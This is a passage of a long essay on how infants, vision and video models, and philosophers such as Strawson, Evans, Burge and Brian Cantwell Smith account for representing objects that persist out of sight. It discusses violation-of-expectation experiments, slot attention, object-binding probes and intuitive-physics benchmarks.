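The full rotation might have been more interesting in itself, so the researchers showed 22 other infants the same movements with the box to one side, where the screen could not hit it. These infants showed no overall preference. Those who saw the full rotation first looked longer at it, but only on the first pair of trials.

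Psychologists have since used the same reasoning, called *violation of expectation*, in many experiments. In *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*, Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) say that longer looking at an unexpected event is evidence of an expectation only if the experiment has appropriate controls.

### Impossible or merely familiar?

Infants who haven't finished taking in a display may prefer to keep looking at it rather than at something new. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants*, argue that this could explain the rotating-screen result. The infants had become used to a full rotation, and the impossible event contained another one.

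Their model makes the problem clear. Let L be an infant's general level of looking, s the effect of a change in the screen's rotation since habituation, b the effect of a change in whether there is a box, and p the effect of impossibility. The model adds s or b if there is a change and subtracts it if there isn't, and does the same with p for impossible and possible events. After habituation to the full rotation without a box, the predictions are:

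Impossible event: L − s + b + p

Possible event: L + s + b − p

The difference in looking time is 2p − 2s. If infants look six seconds longer at the impossible event, they may be responding to the impossibility (p = 3, s = 0), or they may prefer the familiar rotation (p = 0, s = −3).

A group used to the possible event, with its box and shorter rotation, can help separate these explanations. For this group, the difference is 2p + 2s. They should also look six seconds longer at the impossible event if impossibility is responsible, but six seconds longer at the possible event if familiarity is. This assumes that both groups respond to familiarity in the same way.

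Bogartz and colleagues tested 36 infants aged about five and a half months, with 12 in each of three habituation groups, and found that familiarity and novelty explained their looking, while impossibility did not. In a second experiment, 52 infants saw either three or seven trials of a rotating screen with no box, and those who saw only three were more likely to prefer the familiar rotation. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that the 1985 experiment should not count as evidence that infants know about hidden or solid objects. Their objection also applies to the design of *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987), because those infants had also become used to a full rotation without a box.

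The original control partly answers this. Those infants had also become used to the full rotation, so a preference for familiar movement should have made them look longer at it when the box was to one side, but overall they didn't. However, the comparison is imperfect because Baillargeon and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, and the control infants had longer to look at the box before the test. Bogartz and colleagues' failure to find an effect of impossibility isn't conclusive either, because their groups were small, each infant saw each test event only once, and they used a flat board instead of a solid box.

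Other tests make it less likely that infants respond only to familiar movements. Five-month-olds have correctly reasoned about how a visible object and a hidden one would interact, even when they had never seen the two together and had last seen the hidden one three or four minutes earlier. This also counts against the suggestion that infants remember hidden things for only a few seconds, but it makes it more puzzling that infants of this age don't search for hidden toys. Bogartz and colleagues cite later experiments suggesting that difficulty in combining actions probably can't fully explain why they don't search. The rotating screen alone is therefore weak evidence that infants think of the box as still existing. A later section returns to this question.

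### One toy or two

In the rotating-screen experiment, infants saw the box before the screen hid it, so they didn't have to work out how many objects there were. *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) describes many tests of this kind. Judging whether two appearances are of the same thing is harder.

Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, studied whether four-month-olds use continuity of motion to work out how many objects there are. An object disappeared behind one narrow screen and one just like it emerged from behind another, but nothing crossed the gap between the screens, so there had to be two objects. Once the screens were gone, the infants' looking times for one object and for two suggested that they had inferred there were two.

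Xu and Carey used a single screen and different toys. A yellow duck, for example, came out from behind one side of the screen and went back, and then a different toy did the same on the other side. An adult would conclude that there were at least two toys, because a toy duck doesn't turn into a different toy. When the screen came down to reveal either one or two toys, the looking times of 12-month-olds suggested that they had expected two, but those of 10-month-olds didn't. Ten-month-olds could tell there were two objects when the objects' positions made this clear.

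The same age difference appears without a screen. In experiments that Xu describes in *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, infants saw a toy duck sitting on a toy car, or a cup on a shoe. Ten-month-olds didn't use the difference in kind to divide the display into two objects, but they did divide it if they saw one object move separately from the other. Twelve-month-olds divided it without seeing the movement. Xu and Carey explain this by proposing that young infants have one general concept, physical object, and acquire more specific sortals, such as "duck", later.

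This finding doesn't depend on looking times alone. Van de Walle, in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, studied how infants search with their hands and also found that they don't use kinds or properties in this way until about 12 months. A preference for familiar displays can't easily explain the search results.

Ten-month-olds may well see that the duck is yellow, but they don't seem to use its colour to decide how many things there are. Adults who fail to notice that a dot has changed colour while out of sight are in a somewhat similar position, except that they can also think about kinds of object. An infant who relied entirely on position and movement could correctly judge that something is one object and still accept that it went behind a screen as a duck and came out as a ball.

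Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013), in *Fourteen-Month-Old Infants Infer the Continuous Identity of Objects*, point out that infants who succeed at 12 months might only be tracking surface features, without thinking of the toys as belonging to kinds. They argue that by 14 months infants can also use causal properties they can't see to decide whether something is still the same object.

### Perception or thought?

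Spelke came to think that people single out objects through a mechanism that "begins to operate at the point where perception ends", as she wrote in a 1988 paper quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On this view, vision detects surfaces and their shapes, colours and movements, and a more central system groups the surfaces into objects.

Burge holds that perception itself represents objects, and he points to clear cases in which a single sense does so. A reviewer thinks these cases refute only the extreme claim that object perception never happens within one sense, and that it could still be rare. Hardly any of the properties that Burge says vision can attribute indicate objects, so the reviewer suspects that perceptual constancies may provide only the raw materials for representing objects.

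Burge has a good reply about boundaries. A visual system can't attribute a shape to a partly hidden object without settling which surfaces belong to it. Adults' perception of hidden shapes also seems partly independent of what they know. Kellman and Spelke describe an experiment by Michotte and colleagues in which people repeatedly saw what lay behind a cover. The figure still looked like a simple triangle whenever the cover hid its middle, although they knew it wasn't one. If a central system completed the figure using everything they knew, the figure should have stopped looking like a triangle. Spelke could answer that a central system might ignore some of what people know, but such a system would be much more like perception.

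The rotating screen fits Spelke's view better. To expect the screen to stop, an infant has to combine the position of a fully hidden box with the principle that solid things don't pass through each other. Vision alone seems unlikely to do this. Perception may therefore join surfaces into a single thing and follow it, while a later system supplies expectations about what such things can do. The infant experiments support this division less if Bogartz and colleagues are right in the dispute over looking times, because the rotating screen would then show only which movements infants had seen before.

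## Objects in machine vision and video models

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and nothing in it marks where a lizard ends and a leaf begins. Researchers have therefore asked, as psychologists did about infants, whether a vision network groups parts of an image into objects and whether it still represents an object that has gone behind a screen.

### Slots that compete for an image

One approach is to build a network with a component that groups parts of a picture into objects. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) designed such a component in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It has a fixed number of *slots*, which are lists of numbers that start out random and come to describe different parts of the picture. They compared slots to object files because any slot can represent any kind of object.

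An ordinary image network first describes each small region of the picture with a list of numbers, its *features*. The component then goes through these steps three times:

1. It scores how well each slot matches each region. A softmax, a function that turns scores into shares adding up to 1, divides every region among the slots. If m_ij is the score of region i with slot j, that slot's share of the region is exp(m_ij) / Σ_k exp(m_ik), where the sum runs over all the slots.
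2. For each slot, it averages the features of all the regions, weighted by the slot's shares.
3. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's old contents to give its new contents.

Suppose a region showing part of a red ball scores 2 with one slot, 1 with another and 0 with a third. A softmax across the slots turns these scores into shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Because a region's shares add up to 100%, one slot can gain only what the others lose. If the softmax ran across the regions instead, all three slots could settle on the ball and leave out the rest of the picture. After the update, the first slot resembles the ball more closely, so it will probably get a larger share of the ball's other regions in the next round.

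The network learns by rebuilding the original image from the slots. It turns each slot into a separate image and a mask that shows where that image should count. A second softmax across the slots converts the masks into weights, and the weighted sum of the separate images is the rebuilt image. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt image and the original, without object labels.

On computer-generated images of up to six simple solids, the resulting groups scored 98.8 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 100 is a perfect match with the real objects. A network with ordinary layers in place of slot attention scored 60.4. Both scores exclude the background. Photographs are harder, and Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* that slot methods are still too sensitive to low-level features and capture contours and shapes poorly. Several later methods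 try to improve what the slots learn from. *DINOSAUR*, for example, reconstructs the features of a large pretrained network instead of the pixels (*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, 2026).

A slot network learns on its own which regions of a picture belong together, but its designers decided in advance that a picture consists of a few separate things, and chose the number of slots. The original version handled only still pictures, so it could separate one ball from another but could not match a ball to the same ball a moment earlier. Later versions, such as SAVi, extend slots to video.

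### Grouping that nobody built in

Most large vision networks have no slots. A *vision transformer* cuts an image into square patches and revises its description of each patch over many layers. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, investigated whether such networks come to code which patches belong to the same object. They trained a probe on pairs of patches from photographs in which annotators had outlined the objects. For two patches with features x and y, the probe estimates

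P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b),

where training sets W and b, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe multiplies the features of one patch by those of the other because belonging together is a fact about the pair. A linear probe, which only adds up a score for each patch, did much worse.

In DINOv2-Large, a network trained without labels, the probe correctly judged whether two patches came from the same object for 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different" would have been right 72.6% of the time, since most pairs of patches come from different objects. The best result was 82.9% for CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and 76.3% for MAE, which learns to fill in missing pixels. All these networks are transformers, so the grouping seems to come from what they learned, not just their architecture.

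A probe could score well by recognising kinds of object, since a patch of dog and a patch of chair can't belong to the same object. To test whether the probe relied on this, Li and colleagues made a picture containing two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe could separate even the identical cars, but in later layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one. Information about position also faded in the later layers. They suggest that the network first uses position to keep similar things apart and then discards it.

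They also tested whether the network uses this information. They shuffled the component of each patch's features that the probe relies on among the patches of the image. A newly trained output layer's score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the network did worse on its original training task. When they instead averaged the component across each object's patches, the outlining score rose to 37.0%.

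Neither result is conclusive. Shuffling could have damaged other information, a risk Harding warned about with edits of this kind. The improvement is hard to interpret because the researchers used the annotators' outlines to make the edit, which in effect gave the network part of the answer. They say they haven't established a causal link between grouping and performance on such tasks.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used a similar probe to find where the grouping fails. In DINOv3, a later network in the same family, the estimated probability that two patches of a large object belonged together averaged 0.74 when they were less than three patches apart, but 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. The probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on the smallest objects but only 61.6% on the largest. It was also 12 to 13 percentage points more likely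 to join two different objects if they were of the same class, such as two chairs. Simple feature similarity produced only about half this effect.

So the code doesn't correspond closely to the adult idea of an object, which groups the two ends of one bus together but not two parked buses. It seems to reflect both closeness in the image and similarity of kind. This is still more than feature-placing, because the middle layers of DINOv2 can distinguish identical cars. But the cars were in different places in a single picture, so the network could have told them apart by position alone.

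### Measuring surprise

Researchers test for persistence with a version of the violation-of-expectation method used with infants. In place of looking time, they measure the gap between the video that a network predicts and the video that follows. If the network receives C frames starting at time t and predicts the next M, its "surprise" is

S_t = |predicted features − observed features|,

summed over all the features. Researchers repeat this along the clip and average the results. They then compare two clips that are identical except that one contains an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The network is right about the pair if its surprise is greater for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%.

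*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes PLATO, an early system of this kind with objects built in. PLATO had a separate code for each object and a buffer that collected these codes from frame to frame. The dataset supplied every object's outline, so PLATO had to learn how objects behave but not how to tell one object from the next.

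V-JEPA learns from natural videos without object codes or outlines. During training, it receives videos with large blocks missing and predicts the features of the missing parts. An encoder in the network computes those features from the full video. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), V-JEPA identified the impossible clip in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. On IntPhys's private test set, it did at least as well as people recruited online. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, two other sets. A network that predicts pixels and two large models that answer in text did little better than untrained networks.

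The 98% score measures how consistently surprise was higher for impossible clips, not how much higher it was. In the IntPhys clips that tested whether objects continue to exist, average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones. V-JEPA also did no better than untrained networks at detecting when one solid object had passed through another, the kind of event infants saw in the rotating-screen experiment.

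### A harder test

A network might be surprised by something other than the impossibility, just as infants may look longer at a movement because it is familiar. IntPhys and its successor guard against this by using clips in sets of four. In one set from *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a silver ball rolls down a path. A brick blocks the path in two of the clips, and the ball either changes course or goes straight on:

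| | Ball changes course | Ball goes straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the way | Possible | Impossible |
| No brick | Impossible | Possible |

A network that rates every change of course as surprising will be right about the clips without a brick and wrong about the clips with one, so it will score 50%. To score higher, it has to respond to the combination of brick and path.

IntPhys 2 also has realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. Most of the models that had done well on IntPhys fell to about chance. Bordes and colleagues tried many settings for most models and reported the best result for each:

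| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not given | 96.4% |

People had the harder task, since they judged each clip on its own while the video-prediction models compared pairs. The results show that success on IntPhys doesn't carry over to more realistic scenes. Bordes and colleagues think one reason is limited memory, because many video models process only a few seconds at a time. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how the strongest systems of 2026 would do.

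### What a network keeps of a hidden ball

Average surprise is a crude measure because adding up surprise over a whole scene makes it hard to tell whether the impossible event or something elsewhere in the picture caused it, as *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, found an example of this when they showed films of magic tricks to V-JEPA 2. At the moments people found surprising, the model's prediction error reflected only the amount of movement on the screen.

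Xie and Alanwar therefore looked directly at what V-JEPA 2 predicts for the place where a hidden object should be. In their main test, a ball moves across a textured background until they withhold the strip it is about to cross. The network predicts the strip's features from what it has seen. They compare this prediction with the features of two complete videos, one in which the ball continues across the strip and one in which it vanishes. If the prediction is closer to the first, they count the ball as present.

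In one version of V-JEPA 2, the ball was present in 92% of 60 scenes at the first step and in none of them 0.27 seconds later. Two other versions of different sizes lost it almost as quickly. A ball that had stopped before the strip disappeared was present more often, but still in only 41% of scenes on average. A program that copied the last visible features of the strip would have scored 97% or more.

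The encoder still held the missing information. After a box closed over the ball, a probe could tell from the encoder's features for the box whether there was a ball inside, with at least 91% accuracy for three and a half seconds. But the part of the network that makes predictions hardly used this information. When the box opened after half a second, a probe found a ball in the predicted features in only 2% of scenes. Probing only the encoder might have led someone to conclude that the network represents hidden objects and relies on them.

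These results come only from simple animations, and the predictions did retain a faint trace of the ball. The loss of the ball also depends partly on how much of the surrounding picture is visible. When Xie and Alanwar hid 90% of it, as V-JEPA 2's own training does, one of the three versions kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. When plenty of the surroundings are visible, a network may fill a gap from those and have little need to retain what went into it.

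The same version of V-JEPA 2 scored 84.2% on IntPhys in Xie and Alanwar's own tests, although it lost the ball within a third of a second. They then gave it a short course of extra training on animations of balls in boxes. Afterwards it predicted the ball in the box every time, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. That looks like evidence that the benchmark measures whether a network keeps hidden objects, but other courses of training had a similar effect on the score:

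| Extra training | IntPhys score |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Balls in boxes | 93.3% |
| Scenes in which nothing moves | 93.8% |
| Objects that jump to a random place in every frame | 88.7% |

In the last course, no object could be followed from one frame to the next, yet the score still rose by more than four points, perhaps because the network adapted to animated scenes. The ranking of the courses also changed when Xie and Alanwar calculated surprise differently. A good IntPhys score is therefore weak evidence that a network keeps track of hidden objects.

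### Video generators and models that act

Cosmos, which predicts a video piece by piece, did somewhat better than V-JEPA 2 with a ball in a box that stayed where it was. In 87% of scenes, when the box opened after about two seconds, Cosmos gave a ball better odds over an empty box than it did when the ball had left the picture. This fell to 23% if the box had moved. Compared with a weaker control, in which no ball had gone into a box, Cosmos seemed to retain information about the ball in the moving box too, but it gave a ball similar odds when the ball had rolled out of the picture. Its prediction for the moving box was like Strawson's feature-placing statements, amounting to "there's a ball about" rather than "the ball is in that box".

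Other studies evaluate generated videos. *MemoBench* (2026) tested ten models on scenes in which something disappears and comes back, with 360 reference videos for comparison, and found that none reliably kept track of an object while it was out of view. The benchmark is also meant to show whether a generator remembers a scene or only makes up a plausible new one. If the camera turns away from a red mug and back again, a model could draw a convincing red mug without remembering the first one, because kitchens often have them.

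Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, tested 14 video generators with 300 questions on whether objects persist and stay solid. People compared the resulting videos, and these comparisons were used to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The ratings are relative, so they have no chance level, and a highly rated generator may still not make objects persist reliably. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), the best of eight generators scored 57.76 out of 100, but that test covers topics from optics to surface tension, so the score can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two clips.

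There is less evidence about models that predict the effects of actions. V-JEPA 2-AC is a version of V-JEPA 2 trained to do this for planning, but Xie and Alanwar did not test it. V-JEPA learns only from video, and Garrido and colleagues suggest that a system may have to act on objects to learn how they interact. A robot that has to find the cup it put in a cupboard could also use the information that V-JEPA 2's predictor neglects.

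### The same box or a similar one

None of these tests shows whether a network treats an object that reappears as the same one that disappeared. If a red ball goes behind a screen and a red ball comes out, predicting "a red ball" is correct whether or not the network treats the two as the same ball. A test that could tell the difference would have to use a property that the first object has and a lookalike would lack, and that can't be seen when the object reappears.

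Clips of a coin in a closed box could test a video model. The scene has two narrow screens with a gap between them, as in the experiment by Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues on four-month-olds. A coin drops into a box, which closes and slides behind the left-hand screen. A few seconds later, an identical-looking box slides out from behind the right-hand screen and opens. In one version of the clip, a box crosses the gap on the way. In the other, nothing crosses, so there must be two boxes, and the one with the coin is still behind the left-hand screen.

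Researchers could then withhold the inside of the open box and measure whether the network's prediction is closer to a coin or to an empty box, as Xie and Alanwar did with the ball. In the second version, they should also remove the left-hand screen and open the box behind it. The predictions would depend on how the network connects the boxes:

| How the network connects the boxes | A box crosses: right-hand box | Nothing crosses: right-hand box | Nothing crosses: left-hand box |
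|---|---|---|---|
| By a continuous path | Coin | Empty | Coin |
| By looks | Coin | Coin | Coin |
| It has lost the coin | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The left-hand box matters because the crossing gives the network a new view of the box. Without that check, a network that stopped representing the coin whenever the box was out of sight for long would seem to have followed a path. Researchers would also need clips with no coin, in case the network predicts coins in boxes anyway. If the network passed, they could look for the activity that connects the right-hand box to the first one. Removing that activity should remove the predicted coin without changing the box.

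V-JEPA 2 as released would probably give the answers in the last row, since it already loses track of a ball in a single moving box. The versions with extra training on boxes are better candidates because they predict a ball only if one went into the box, but their tests didn't include a second, identical box that had stayed empty.

A related experiment with real hands shows how such training can go wrong. Xie and Alanwar edited a coin into films of an open palm that then closed and opened again. One predictor trained on these films predicted a coin in 75% of cases when the hand had closed on it, and in every case when the coin had gone before the hand closed. Further training, which included the encoder and examples of a coin that had gone, corrected this on the few films kept for testing. Before that, the predictor had learned to expect a coin in a hand that had once held one, without keeping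 track of where the coin was.

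## Representing an object that is out of reach of the senses

Someone who thinks a coin is still in a closed box thinks of it as existing while she can't perceive it. In *Individuals* (1959), P. F. Strawson argued that this thought depends on the idea of space, or something very like it. He began by distinguishing a person's own states from everything else. A pain ends when she stops feeling it, but if the coin is not one of her states, it can go on existing when she isn't perceiving it. It then makes sense for her to distinguish finding the same coin again from finding another just like it. If it is the same coin, it must have existed somewhere in the meantime.

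### A world of sounds

Strawson tested whether the last step needs space by imagining a creature whose only sense is hearing. People can often tell where a noise comes from, but he thought they could do this only because their other senses connect sounds with places. The sounds the creature hears have pitch, loudness and an order in time, but no location.

Suppose the creature hears a note for a minute, then silence for a minute, then a note just like the first. A single note may have continued unheard through the silence, or one note may have ended and another begun. The creature can't make this distinction because, although it can tell when it heard each note, its world has no place where a note could have continued unheard.

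Strawson then added a *master sound*, which the creature always hears and whose pitch varies. For example, when the pitch is low, the creature also hears a violin playing a tune. As the pitch rises, the violin fades and the creature begins to hear a drum. Half a minute later the pitch falls again, and the violin is half a minute further into its tune. This suggests that the violin was playing all along "at" the low pitch while the creature was "at" the high one. The pitch of the master sound functions in some ways like a place, and Strawson treated it as an analogue of space.

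### Evans on why we perceive what we do

Replying to Strawson in "Things Without the Mind" (1980), Gareth Evans doubted that such patterns would give the creature the idea of an unheard sound. The creature could predict that it would hear the violin if the pitch fell, without believing that anything was going on in the meantime. A music app could produce the same pattern by timing how long a listener pauses a song and skipping ahead by that amount when she resumes.

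Evans thought the creature would need some idea of what is there now that makes its prediction true. The way a thing sounds is a poor candidate because it is so closely tied to someone's hearing it. Shape and solidity are better candidates. Mandik points out in *Objectivity Without Space* that philosophers have traditionally explained such *primary properties* by how things occupy and move through space.

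Evans also held that anyone who thinks of things as existing unperceived needs a simple theory of why she perceives what she does when she does. According to this theory, what she perceives depends both on what is there and on whether she is in a position to perceive it. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that her mug is on the kitchen table, and that she would notice it 90% of the time if it were there in plain view. She looks and doesn't see it. The probability that it is there falls to

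(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 29%.

If a cereal box blocks her view of the spot, she would not see the mug even if it were there, so the probability stays at 80%. She needs something like Evans's theory to understand why not seeing the mug counts against its being there when her view is clear but not when it is blocked.

Mandik thinks that space has "not much" to do with objectivity. On his theory, an objective judgment attributes a property that something can have even if no one represents it as having it. Being made of titanium is such a property, but being disgusting isn't. The judgment must also attribute the property to a particular thing. A parrot trained to call out colours and shapes might say "red blue square circle" both for a red square beside a blue circle and for a blue square beside a red circle. It would be placing features without attributing them to particular things,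 so it could not say which thing was red.

By Mandik's standard, the creature in the world of sounds could make objective judgments about a tune without any idea of space, as long as the tune can be, for example, fast even if no one thinks it is. But Mandik's theory concerns what a judgment is about, whereas Strawson asked what someone must understand to think of a thing as independent of her. The creature might correctly judge that the tune is fast without having any idea that the tune could continue unheard.

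Mandik also distinguishes two kinds of independence, existing outside every mind and existing without being represented. The thought that grass is green can't exist without a mind, but it can exist without anybody thinking about that thought. Strawson's argument about the coin needs both kinds of independence, because the coin is supposed to be neither a state of the woman nor dependent on her noticing it.

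### Does a perceiver have to understand this?

Tyler Burge thinks that Strawson and Evans demand far too much thought of perceivers. He calls their mistake *Individual Representationalism*. *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* describes this as the view that a creature can represent the objective world only if it also represents the conditions that make such representation possible. One such condition is that a mug can exist when nobody sees it. Burge accepts this condition but denies that a child has to know about it to see a mug. Her visual system only has to work in a way that suits a world where mugs can exist unseen.

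The charge seems right about perception, but Burge's case against Strawson depends partly on an uncharitable reading. Strawson defined a "non-solipsistic consciousness" as the consciousness of a being that has a use for distinguishing itself and its states from things that are neither. Burge objects that this makes any creature without the distinction a solipsist by default. He admits in a footnote that the passage doesn't commit Strawson to Individual Representationalism if "solipsist" means only what Strawson says it means, but he insists that the word keeps its ordinary meaning. This is odd, because philosophers often give words special senses, as Burge himself does with "individualism".

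Burge is rather quick to reject Evans's view that a person can think about a particular thing only if she can tell it apart from all others. He replies that this is hardly self-evident and that other philosophers were already attacking it when Evans wrote, but Evans knew of their attacks and argued against them. Burge's own counterexample still has force. A person can apparently think about someone whose name she has overheard, even though she knows nothing that would distinguish him from anyone else.

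Much of the dispute disappears if perceiving an object and conceiving of it as independent are different abilities. A frog can perceive a fly that exists independently of the frog, and Burge's theory explains what this involves. Strawson and Evans can still be right about what it takes to think of the fly as something that would be there even if no frog were looking. On this reading, their accounts describe a kind of understanding that perception alone doesn't provide, but they don't show that animals and infants fail to perceive objects.

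Many creatures may have abilities that fall between the two. If the infants who watched the rotating screen expected it to stop, they kept representing a box they could no longer see, but they need not have had any idea why they couldn't see it. A child would show better evidence of having Evans's simple theory if, when she couldn't see a toy, she responded to the particular obstacle, moving a cushion that was in front of the toy or turning on the light if the room was dark. Burge might still say that her mind works in accordance with the theory without representing it, as her visual system does with the principles of constancy. That reply would be less convincing if she could also work out, from where another person was standing, that he couldn't see the toy.

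Burge thinks that Evans relied on unstated arguments connecting perceptual representation with consciousness, and consciousness with the capacity for thought. Blindsight seems to count against the first connection. People with this condition, which is caused by brain damage, report experiencing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they do well above chance when asked to guess, for example, the orientation of a line there.

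*Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* replies that conscious seeing contributes something that Burge leaves out. If a sceptic asks how a person knows that a table is red, rather than having some other property that fits the same abstract description, she can answer that she means the property she is looking at. Someone with blindsight can't give this answer. But this contribution depends on the table being present to her, so it can't by itself explain how she keeps thinking about the table after she leaves the room.

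### Keeping in step with the sun

Strawson asked what a thinker must be able to conceive, whereas Smith's *On the Origin of Objects* starts with physical contact and what happens when it breaks. *The middle distance* (2019), drossbucket's blog post about the book, describes Smith's example of a sunflower that turns as the sun moves. The sun's rays make it turn, so its heading corresponds to the sun's position much as the bend in a thermostat's strip corresponds to the temperature. The sunflower stops when the sun goes behind a redwood, but Smith's imaginary *super-sunflower* keeps turning at a quarter of a degree per minute, the sun's apparent speed.

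If the redwood hides the sun for 40 minutes, the sun moves 10 degrees before it reappears. The ordinary sunflower is then pointing 10 degrees away from it, but the super-sunflower is facing it. Smith calls this *non-effective tracking* because the sun has no effect on the plant while the plant keeps up with it. He considers it a forerunner of meaning. Toribio explains that Smith does not count tracking under constant causal contact as registration. The plant itself has to maintain its coordination with the sun, which moves as it always does.

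The break in contact also makes error possible. Suppose a super-sunflower turns at only 0.2 degrees per minute. While the sun is behind the redwood, the flower turns 8 degrees and ends up 2 degrees short of the sun. Its own mechanism failed to match the sun's motion, and nothing outside forced it to point where it did.

But a system can be wrong about an object without losing contact with it. People who look into an Ames room misjudge things in plain view. Smith could answer that only light reaches their eyes, so they are separated from the room even while they look at it. But then an ordinary frog watching a fly is also separated from it, and can be wrong about the fly before it goes out of sight. Losing contact is one clear way for error to arise, but probably not the only one.

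His other examples come from computing. A computer stores a *word* of 32 bits, each 1 or 0, together with a check code that gives the number of 1s. If there are 19, the code is 010011, which is 19 in binary. If a cosmic ray later changes one of the 1s to 0, the word contains 18 but the code is still 19, so the computer can detect the fault. The code would be useless if it changed whenever the word did, because it would always match, or if it changed at random. A file cache, which keeps a copy of data for faster access, similarly has to resemble the original without being tied to it at every moment.

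Smith calls the range between rigid connection and complete disconnection the *middle distance*. He contrasts our world with two in which nothing could represent anything. In one, interlocking gears all turn together, so no part can lose contact with another. In the other, particles drift through empty space and never interact. Our world has what Smith calls "flex or slop". A moth can fly off without moving much else, and a computer can rearrange its record of a warehouse without moving any crates.

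A check code doesn't represent its word as an object, and Smith agrees that such examples fall short. In a passage that drossbucket quotes in the comments, he says that simple trackers compensate for the separation but don't yet "exploit" it. He says little about what exploiting it would involve. A commenter gives the example of someone who sees fish in a stream, goes home for a rod and bait, asks a friend to heat a pan, and comes back to catch them. Her preparations make sense only if the fish are still there, although she can't see them while she makes them.

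A super-sunflower does only one thing, which is to turn with the sun, even when a tree hides it. It doesn't distinguish, as Evans does, between a thing that is hidden and a thing that has gone, since it would keep turning in the same way if the sun had burnt out behind the tree. It still tracks a hidden object better than the video model V-JEPA 2, which soon lost track of a hidden moving ball.

Smith illustrates the more demanding ability with an acrobat who leaps around a stage while keeping a torch beam on one spot. Corazzon's *Brian Cantwell Smith On the Origins of Objects* reproduces a description of this image by the philosopher Hugh Clapin. If the acrobat is standing 4 metres from the spot and steps 1 metre to the side, she has to turn the torch by about 14 degrees to keep the beam there. Smith thinks a creature comes to treat something outside itself as a single stable thing by compensating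 in this way for many changes in itself.

### This stick or whatever is in the drive

Smith returned to the problem in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in an example that drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* quotes. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the trickster's stick. Smith says the computer can't distinguish the particular stick from the description "what is in the drive", which fits whichever stick is there at the time.

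He uses the example to argue against those who hoped to explain intelligence through a body's direct interaction with its surroundings. The computer interacts well with whatever is in slot A, but it has no connection to the first stick once that stick is gone.

Many USB sticks have a serial number that a computer can read. The computer could store this number when the user clicks, check it again before copying, and refuse the trickster's stick, unless the trickster had copied the number too. The check replaces the description "what is in the drive" with a longer one, "what is in the drive and has this number", which another stick can also satisfy.

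A person would also fail to notice a perfect duplicate. If thinking about a particular stick required being able to tell it from every other, she could not think about her own, and Burge's objection to Evans would apply to Smith too. Smith's stronger point is that the computer, unlike the person, has no means of understanding the two situations as different. If a friend says, "I swapped your stick while you were out", she understands that she was wrong, even though the stick in her hand looks the same. She may then ask where hers is, which makes sense because she thinks of it as existing somewhere else, as Strawson said she must.

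Smith thinks that representation exists to let a system behave appropriately towards things beyond its immediate causal reach, and that it does this through a vast network of social practices. In this case, the friend's confession restores the owner's contact with her stick. Smith also requires that she care about getting the right stick and defer to how things really are, which a later section covers.

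### Toribio's objection

Smith wanted to explain how the division between subject and object arises, so he couldn't assume it at the start. He therefore wrote about an "s-region" and an "o-region" of the world, which are on their way to becoming a subject and an object. Toribio objects that these terms bring the division back in. Smith presents them as a temporary aid, but she thinks they still play the same role as "subject" and "object", and that even the book's final account doesn't clearly get rid of them.

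His definition of non-effective tracking supports her objection. It describes coordination that is in some way essential to the "existence or well-being" of a system. Anyone who applies this to the super-sunflower must already have separated the plant from the soil and air around it and decided what counts as well-being for a plant.

Toribio also compares Smith's account with dynamical systems theory, which describes how the state of a system changes over time. Such systems often settle into a stable pattern, called an *attractor*, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Smith's objects are supposed to emerge similarly from the interaction of the two regions. But a theorist can find an attractor only after choosing which variables to follow, such as the marble's position and speed. A theorist who refuses to assume anything about which features of the world matter can't make that choice.

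In the extracts that Corazzon collects, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asks why Smith doesn't simply assume that there are tables and mountains, as scientists do. Smith replies that what counts as one object depends partly on the projects of those who pick it out, so a theory of representation that takes objects for granted would be circular. When an amoeba splits, biologists don't need to decide whether it has died or is now one of the two new amoebas. Smith also owned an old redwood with large shoots around its base, some of them 50 feet high, and he thought scientists neither knew nor cared how many trees there were.

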